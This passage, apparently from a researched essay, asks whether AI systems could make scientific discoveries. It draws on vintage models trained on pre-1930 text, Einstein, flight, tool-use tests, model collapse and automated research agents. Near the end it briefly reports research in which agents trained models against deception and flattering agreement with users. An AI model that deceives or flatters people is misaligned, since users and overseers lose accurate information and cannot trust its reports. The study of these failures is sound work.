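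Talkie's answers also included facts from after its training cutoff. When asked who was US president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. *Introducing talkie* reports that the model could also give a few details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later facts can get into the training data through wrongly dated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes added to old texts. Post-training may also have introduced them, because Anthropic's Claude models graded Talkie's answers and held practice conversations with it. After this process, an earlier version wrote in the list style of modern websites.

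Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder to keep later language out of their model, TypewriterLM, which learned from 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. In post-training, each answer could use only words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a few common words such as "the", but Claude wrote some of the questions.

The table compares the three with a small modern model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The scores, from Luo and colleagues, are for easy school science questions on which guessing would get about 25 per cent. The table also compares the arithmetic needed to train each model with that for GPT-3, using the common estimate of 6 × weights × tokens processed.

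| Model | Latest text | Weights | Tokens of text | Training arithmetic compared with GPT-3 | Science score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | about 1/700 | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | about 1/50 | 43% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | about 1/15 | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 36 trillion | about 2.7 times | 77% |

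### What small models can and can't tell us

A model that gets most easy science questions wrong is unlikely to discover relativity. GPT-3 had far more training than any of these vintage models, including on a great deal of modern mathematics, but it couldn't have produced the proofs of 2026 either. The failures of vintage models are therefore weak evidence about what a much larger one could do.

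Building a larger one is difficult because old text is limited and much of it is poorly scanned. In experiments for Talkie, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

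Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In September, *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, still used the version of Talkie with 13 billion weights. On questions about historical knowledge, Talkie scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2, so the modern model knew far more about Talkie's own period. In a Polish article from October, *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, Wilkowski (2026) says that researchers still lack enough ready-to-use historical text for very large models.

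The test doesn't work on the largest models because their training data includes many descriptions of relativity. Telling a model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't remove what it has learned. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns known discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms, but a model may still recognize a famous idea in plain language.

Another approach is to test models on research published after their training data ended. *InquiTree* (2026) asked models to reconstruct the research in scientific papers, and all but one did clearly worse on papers from after their cutoff. This suggests that memory helped them with the older papers, though the newer ones may also have been harder. Either way, few papers contain a new theory on the scale of relativity.

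### Deduction, induction and abduction

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the problem goes deeper than size. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds, which Peirce illustrated with beans:

| Kind of reasoning | What you know | What you conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag | These beans are white |
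| Induction | These beans are from this bag, and they are white | All the beans in the bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white | These beans are from the bag |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. The beans in the last row could have come from somewhere else, but the guess would explain their colour. Zahavy also uses "abduction" to mean inventing a new rule to explain a surprising fact, which is the "jump" he thinks language models can't make.

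Zahavy accepts that models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction. He thinks a model given the assumptions Einstein had by 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity. It might even avoid one of Einstein's mistakes. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but they lost two years by dropping them in the mistaken belief that they didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity was weak. But Zahavy doesn't think a model could have come up with the equivalence principle.

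His main reason is that there was so little data to learn from. The only known failure of Newton's theory was that it left unexplained about 43 arcseconds per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. Mercury travels some 540 million arcseconds around the Sun in that time, so the error was about one part in 12 million. Astronomers had suggested that an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, was responsible. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost none left, and it might well have added a planet rather than replaced Newton's gravity with curved space and time.

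General relativity predicts that on each trip around the Sun, an orbit turns by an extra angle of

Δφ = 6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²)

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, a and e describe the size and shape of the orbit, and c is the speed of light. For Mercury, this is about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury makes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. Einstein announced this result in November 1915, eight years after his thought about falling, so Mercury helped confirm the theory but hadn't suggested it.

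Zahavy is right that Einstein wasn't fitting a curve to data, but Einstein did have something to explain. Newton's theory uses mass to measure both how much an object resists being pushed and how strongly gravity pulls on it. Loránd Eötvös's experiments had shown that the two measures were equal to within about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory didn't explain why. Newton's gravity also acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity. Zahavy thinks an AI could find a conflict like this by searching the literature. Developers could reward a model for noticing contradictions even when the existing theory makes accurate predictions.

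Models can also do some kinds of abduction. When a programmer asks why a program crashed, a model has to reason from a surprising result to a possible cause. Zahavy says that Chollet's ARC puzzles require abduction too, and models have become good at the first two versions. He considers the puzzles incomplete tests because they don't involve imagining a physical experience, as Einstein did when he thought about how a falling person would feel. He proposes giving models a simulated world where they can act, for instance by cutting a lift's cable.

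That might help, but nobody has shown it to be necessary. Einstein had never ridden in a lift accelerating through empty space. He combined ordinary experiences of falling and being pushed, and people have written a lot about both. Zahavy argues from one famous discovery and reports no experiment, so the claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump is much stronger than the evidence for it.

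His own account also shows a problem with the 1911 cutoff. Einstein had the idea behind the equivalence principle in 1907 and had written about it by 1911. A model trained on text up to that year could have read about the jump and would only have to work out its consequences, which Zahavy thinks is the easier part. A test of whether a model could make the jump itself would need training text that stops before Einstein wrote about it.

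### What would a model have predicted about flight?

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg use the Wright brothers to make a similar argument. Around 1900, many attempts to build a powered aeroplane had failed, and eminent scientists had written that it was impossible or impractical. Felin and Holweg argue that a model trained on that writing would have repeated this view. In October 1903 The New York Times guessed that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, and the Wrights flew ten weeks later. Felin and Holweg think the brothers succeeded because they had a theory of how flight could work and used it to decide what to test, even though the existing evidence was discouraging.

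A model doesn't have to adopt the majority's opinion, though. Optimists such as Octave Chanute and Otto Lilienthal had also written about flight, and the Wrights studied their work. A model that continued a letter from one of these optimists might suggest further designs. The unit distance proof is more direct evidence, because the model reached a conclusion that most experts thought was false.

The Wrights' experiments are harder to replace. They calculated the lift of a wing as

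L = k · A · v² · C

where A is the wing's area, v is its speed through the air, C depends on its shape and angle, and k is a constant. In the units they used, engineers commonly took k to be 0.005, a figure from the eighteenth century. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they expected. From their own measurements, they settled on a value of about 0.0033, which reduced the predicted lift by a third, and they built a small wind tunnel to compare wing shapes. Samuel Langley had already published a lower value for k, so a model could have found both numbers in the literature. It would still have needed measurements to know which was right.

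This limitation applies to a model that can only read, but not necessarily to a larger system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes programs that predict from systems that form hypotheses, test them and revise their beliefs. King's robot Adam did the latter with yeast in the 2000s. It represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments to decide between them, ran those experiments with laboratory equipment and updated the probability of each hypothesis. People had limited Adam to one area of biology, but within that area it could learn something nobody had written down.

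### Choosing which ideas to pursue

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, divide discoveries in physics into three rough categories. The first contains new solutions and predictions, such as an AI's prediction of a protein's shape. The second contains new equations and laws, such as Kepler's. The third contains new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. In July 2026 they could list AI discoveries in the first two categories but none in the third.

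Unlike Zahavy, they don't think models lack creativity. Their examples of creativity include a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts had not expected, the unit distance proof, and a counterexample that Anthropic's Fable found to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. Mathematicians found the counterexample hard to interpret, but later worked out a geometric explanation and generalized it.

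Shalyt and colleagues argue that novel ideas are easy to find in a large enough search space, and that the hard part is judging which strange idea is worth years of work. The best physicists seem to have a feel for this but rarely write down how they do it, so a model has little to learn it from. Training on text and on people's ratings also favours ideas that seem plausible to most experts, while a revolutionary idea tends to look wrong at first.

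The unit distance result shows that a model can pursue an unpopular idea for the length of one attempt, and people could check its proof soon afterwards. Einstein took eight years to turn the equivalence principle into a complete theory, and astronomers didn't measure the Sun's bending of starlight until 1919, 12 years after he proposed the principle. Reinforcement learning works best when a verifier can check many attempts quickly. It is much harder to use when the only reliable test is years away, though a model could get some earlier feedback by checking a theory for contradictions.

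Shalyt and colleagues also consider whether physics itself might be the obstacle. The remaining theories may be too complicated to find, or impossible to test with existing equipment. This explanation would become more likely if an AI could rediscover old theories and find simple laws in invented worlds, but still couldn't produce new theories of the real world.

### What would a fair test look like?

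A fair test would start with discoveries easier than general relativity. The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha suggests Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses, because Kepler already had Tycho Brahe's observations and mainly had to analyse them. This was still difficult, because the observations gave the position of Mars as seen from Earth, and Kepler had to correct for the Earth's orbit before he knew what that orbit was. In the 1970s and 1980s, a program called BACON rediscovered forms of several scientific laws, using tables of the relevant quantities supplied by its programmers.

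The model would also need much more training than Talkie has had. Talkie's post-training taught it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, whereas the models behind the results of 2026 also had extensive training in solving problems. Developers could add practice that reveals nothing about later science, such as mathematics problems with a proof checker or simulations that follow Newton's laws.

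Researchers can look for leaks by measuring how well a model predicts text about later events. Levine and colleagues calculated Talkie's loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The average loss was higher for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. In a similar test with 2,344 events, Luo and colleagues found that vintage models did worse on events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's results changed little across the years. These averages show that a cutoff broadly works, but they can't rule out a few pages about relativity in the training data, which might be enough for the model to reproduce the theory.

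Testers could avoid giving hints by taking their questions from people who didn't know the answers. In 1900, for example, Lord Kelvin gave a lecture on two "clouds" over physics. One was the failure of experiments to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Testers could give a model Kelvin's lecture instead of a prompt written by someone who knows which details turned out to matter.

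The judges should also see all the model's answers. If it produces 1,000 explanations of the photoelectric effect, someone who knows quantum mechanics can probably find one that sounds right. A stricter test would require the model to choose one explanation and derive from it a number that an experiment could check.

Even then, it may be hard to say what counts as the same discovery. Before Einstein's paper on special relativity, Hendrik Lorentz had published an equation for time in a moving system:

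t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here t and x are the time and position of an event for someone at rest, and v is the speed of the moving system. *Henri Poincare Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (2026) points out that summaries of Lorentz's 1904 results were available in Bern, where Einstein worked, before he submitted his paper. Einstein derived the same equation from two simple principles. According to Zahavy, Henri Poincaré had called t′ a fictitious time, while Einstein said it was simply time. If v is 60 per cent of the speed of light, a moving clock records only eight seconds for every ten that pass for someone at rest. A model that repeated Lorentz's mathematics might satisfy a rule about formal equivalence without producing Einstein's idea.

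Large models could instead take tests set in invented worlds, such as DiscoverPhysics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses this approach, with plans registered in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable scoring method afterwards. But a model can succeed without inventing a new framework if the invented laws are variations on familiar ones, such as gravity with a different exponent.

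Nearly all physicists of Einstein's time would have failed this test too. More than a thousand worked at universities in the early 1900s, many with access to much the same journals as Einstein, and almost none were looking for a theory like his. We wouldn't conclude that they couldn't solve problems, so we shouldn't conclude that about a single model because it fails. To compare models with physics as a whole, we would need a large population of them, as in the sealed world that Byrnes imagined.

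## Do AI systems build on their own inventions, as human societies do?

Einstein could work on gravity because earlier physicists had left him Newton's equations and Eötvös's measurements. Similarly, a population of models can build on its own inventions only if it keeps its good results and starts later attempts from them. AI systems have begun to do this, mostly in software, where a program can check each result quickly. People still choose most of the problems and build most of the equipment.

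### Are language models more like libraries than inventors?

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print and markets instead of with intelligent agents. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into a number that anyone can use. A language model does something similar with what millions of people have written, so someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

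On this view, such technologies pass on and reorganize knowledge, but someone first has to discover it by acting on the world and changing their mind when things go wrong. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do that. In March 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from being able to, and that making language models larger wouldn't help. A 2026 article, *AI as Social Technology*, still calls it a category error to think that these models will develop into self-motivated agents.

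The comparison explains well where a base model's knowledge comes from. It fits less well once a model has learned from whether its own programs ran or its own proofs passed a checker, because those results are information that no writer supplied. A system can also both pass on existing knowledge and discover new knowledge, as a teacher who does research does.

### Drawing a circle without a compass

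Gopnik and two colleagues tested the difference between passing on knowledge and inventing. They asked people and models to choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. People associate the ruler with a compass, but tracing round the teapot would work. In a separate task, participants chose the object that went best with the compass, and the expected answer was the ruler.

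Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, reported these scores over a series of such problems:

| Participants | Chose the associated object when asked what goes with the tool | Chose the useful object when asked to do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
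| Claude (2023) | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Random guessing would score 33 per cent. The oldest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored far below that on the second task, so it was biased against the useful object. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for inventing tools.

These scores are now out of date. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that GPT-4's score was closer to the children's than the children's was to the adults'. They wrote 20 new problems, so that models couldn't have memorized the answers, and offered four objects for each. GPT-4o scored 86 per cent when prompted to consider each object in turn, and people scored 88 per cent. GPT-3.5 never chose a wig for sweeping a floor, while GPT-4o always did, with the explanation that the hair could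 act like bristles.

With nine objects to choose from, people scored 79 per cent and GPT-4o scored 71, though this time the researchers hadn't asked it to consider each object in turn. Both GPT models also did badly when asked to choose a tool for cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. They chose a peeler, whereas most people realised they could use the edge of a ruler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that such uses may be hard to learn without handling the objects.

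A harder test from May 2026 describes the parts of household objects and asks which part of which object would solve a problem. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) found that ten models chose the intended object 51 per cent of the time, but both the intended object and the intended part only 19 per cent. Each object has about seven parts, so once the models had the right object, they chose the part better than chance. The answer key is a weakness. GPT-5.2 wrote both the problems and the key, then matched its own key only 18 per cent of the time. A model would also be marked wrong for choosing a different part that worked. All the models in these tests are now several releases old.

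Yiu and colleagues describe another experiment that comes closer to discovery. Children played with a machine that lit up when they put certain blocks, or combinations of blocks, on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying things. Language models of the time received written descriptions of the same trials and couldn't work out the rule. Some of them cited the researchers' earlier articles about the machine, so even a correct answer might have come from their training data.

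### What happens when models learn from models?

If models are to build on one another's work, some of their output has to become training material. Training on this output carelessly makes models worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate the same amount of text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

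Rare things disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain technique, and each generation writes 1,000 documents. The chance that none of them mentions it is

(1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

If a technique is missing from the text one model generates, a model trained only on that text won't learn it, and neither will later models trained the same way. Over successive generations, common material displaces rare material and each model adds its own mistakes, a process called model collapse. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse doesn't occur if developers keep the human text and add the generated text to it.

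Small human populations can lose skills in a similar way, as in Henrich's model of Tasmania. But the learners in his model copy the most skilled person they can find, while each AI model in the collapse experiment was trained on all of the previous model's output, regardless of quality.

Selection helps models too. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. The model produced 50 candidate answers to each problem. The candidate it rated most probable was accurate to within 1 per cent on 19 per cent of problems, but at least one of the 50 was that accurate on 60 per cent. The model often produced a good answer without rating it the most probable.

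The verifier that picks out the good answers doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier keeps a correct answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. The correct answers that survive outnumber the wrong ones if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which means

p < φ / (φ + ψ)

If the verifier keeps 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, the limit is 0.9. Feng and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a simple enough learner, a new model trained on the answers the verifier keeps becomes perfectly accurate below this limit and completely wrong above it. Results from real training are less clear-cut, but they found that imperfect selection also prevented collapse when a language model learned to summarize news. Llama 3, though the stronger model, did worse than Llama 2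 at choosing among Llama 2's summaries.

The verifier's mistakes matter more over many rounds of training. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had learned to draw digits from only 500 images. After 40 rounds of training on its own drawings, filtered by a verifier that supplied the extra information, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on 60,000 images. Their mathematical analysis of a simpler case shows that such a model eventually converges on the verifier's estimate of the right answer, so if the verifier is biased, the early gains stop and may reverse.

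People face the same problem when they select by a substitute for what they want. Taste happened to be a good guide to safety for the Tukanoan cooks. A hunter comparing two bows has a better test, because how far a bow shoots doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Models that check one another's essays have no such test, but models that write programs can test them by running them.

DeepSeek's work on R1 shows how well a smaller model can learn methods that a larger one found by trial and error. A model with 32 billion weights scored 47 per cent on the 2024 AIME problems after its own reinforcement learning. The same base model scored 73 per cent when it was trained instead on selected solutions written by the much larger R1.

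### AI research and computer chips

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so each generation of models helps to build the next. That share doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the work, since programmers would have written much of the code anyway. Experiments in which AI agents do the research themselves are more informative.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open problem, which was how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

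(score with the method − score of the weak model) / (score with correct labels − score of the weak model)

For example, if the weak model scores 60 and training on correct labels gives 80, a method that reaches 75 recovers 0.75 of the gap.

According to Anthropic, the agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, a summary of the experiment, reports that two human experts reached 0.23 after seven days. The experts had much less working time, perhaps 112 hours between them if they kept to eight-hour days. According to the summary, the nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, shared a forum and a store of code, so one agent could use what another had found.

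*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this to ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattering agreement with the user. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them and tried again. Their best methods still worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 per cent. Starting the agents with ideas from experienced researchers didn't improve the results.

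That last finding is hard to reconcile with the view that models only pass on what people know. But the agents had a great advantage over most researchers, because public tests already measured all ten failures. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to such well-understood failures.

AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini models in its search, is the most direct case of an AI system improving the technology it depends on. Its developers reported in 2025 that it had sped up one of the main calculations in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which shortened the whole training run by 1 per cent. It would take 69 successive savings of that size to halve the training time. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers checked the change before accepting it.

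Google has designed several generations of these chips with the help of AlphaChip, a program that learns by reinforcement where to place blocks of circuitry. It isn't a language model. Google says that practice on earlier chips helps it with later ones, but other researchers have disputed whether it does better than good conventional software. Developers nevertheless train new AI models on chips designed partly by AI, so AI does help produce later AI, although people run most of the stages.

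### Laboratories and a disputed discovery

Physical experiments are slower to automate. Eve, the successor to the robot Adam, selected compounds to screen as possible drugs. King considers Eve the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories, in which the results of one set of experiments determine what the equipment does next. Language models have since made such laboratories easier to program. In 2023, for example, a system called Coscientist searched the literature, wrote code and controlled equipment to carry out chemical reactions.

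In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. It mixed and heated powders and identified the products with X-rays. When a recipe failed, it used its record of earlier reactions to choose another, and so built on its own results in the ordinary sense. But other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and argued that A-Lab had misidentified many products and made no new materials. The robots could repeat a recipe reliably, but the check on the products was too weak to establish what they had made.

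In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that nobody yet knew what the new system did. It also quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

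Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times in September that Claude doesn't train on users' conversations and that the company's biologists can't read them. Two groups searching similar databases could also find the same enzymes independently. Until we know how much guidance the agents had, the case is poor evidence that AI can choose a biological question, though it is reasonable evidence that agents can search a large body of data quickly.

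| Work | Who chose the problem | Who built the apparatus | What later work can start from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's alignment agents | Researchers | Researchers supplied the models, computers and tests | Training methods that also work on larger models |
| AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini | Google's engineers | Google's engineers, including the scoring programs | Faster code for training the next models |
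| AlphaChip | Chip designers | Google and its chip manufacturers | Chip layouts, and a program that has had more practice |
| A-Lab | Researchers, using a database of predicted compounds | Researchers built the robots and furnaces | A record of which powders react, if the identifications are right |
| CRISPR-like enzymes | Disputed | Biologists had sequenced the DNA, and Anthropic ran the agents | A candidate for laboratory tests |

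### Memory, factories and goals

People remember what they learn from an experiment, but most language models have fixed weights once they are in use, so an agent has to write down what it learns for other agents to read. *TerraLingua* (2026) tested how far knowledge can build up this way, using simulated agents that live on a grid, need food and eventually die, but can leave documents behind. Later agents extended these documents, and some groups developed rules and a division of labour. However, the agents had already learned about such institutions from human writing, and the grid offered little to discover, so the experiment only weakly resembles the sealed world Byrnes imagined. An AI system also did much of the analysis.

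People keep knowledge outside themselves too, in books, so doing this is not necessarily a weakness. But Byrnes doubts that reading notes can replace the practice that makes someone good at a new subject. Developers can avoid relying on notes alone by training the next model on the best work of the last one. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) proposes making this a regular cycle, in which a population of models produces ideas, checks them, stores the ones that pass and is then trained on them. A delay of months between models would be much shorter than a human generation.

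AI systems are much further from making their own equipment. A toolmaker at Lomekwi needed only stones. A machine that prints chips with extreme ultraviolet light has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries, and thousands of people install and maintain these machines. Software can help design a better chip, but it can't yet mine the quartz, polish the mirrors or repair the pumps without people. AI systems therefore depend on human industry, but that isn't a reason to deny that they solve problems.

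Choosing what to investigate may be the more important difference. King thinks people are still better at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, worries that AI will make science narrower, and cites a study of 41 million papers in which research using AI covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower. This difference may partly reflect which fields had enough data to adopt AI early. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) raises a similar concern about culture in general, because models reproduce present-day norms and their output then shapes the training data of later models.

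Djajadikerta uses cholera to illustrate the problem. In 1849 the statistician William Farr found that fewer people died of it on higher ground in London, which fitted his belief that bad air caused the disease. A model trained on Farr's tables could have predicted deaths very well without linking them to water, because the tables were organized around air. In 1854 the physician John Snow went from house to house in south London asking which company supplied the water. He found 315 deaths per 10,000 houses among one company's customers and 37 among another's. He needed no microscope and very little arithmetic. An AI agent that could request new observations could do the same, but it would first need a reason to ask about water.
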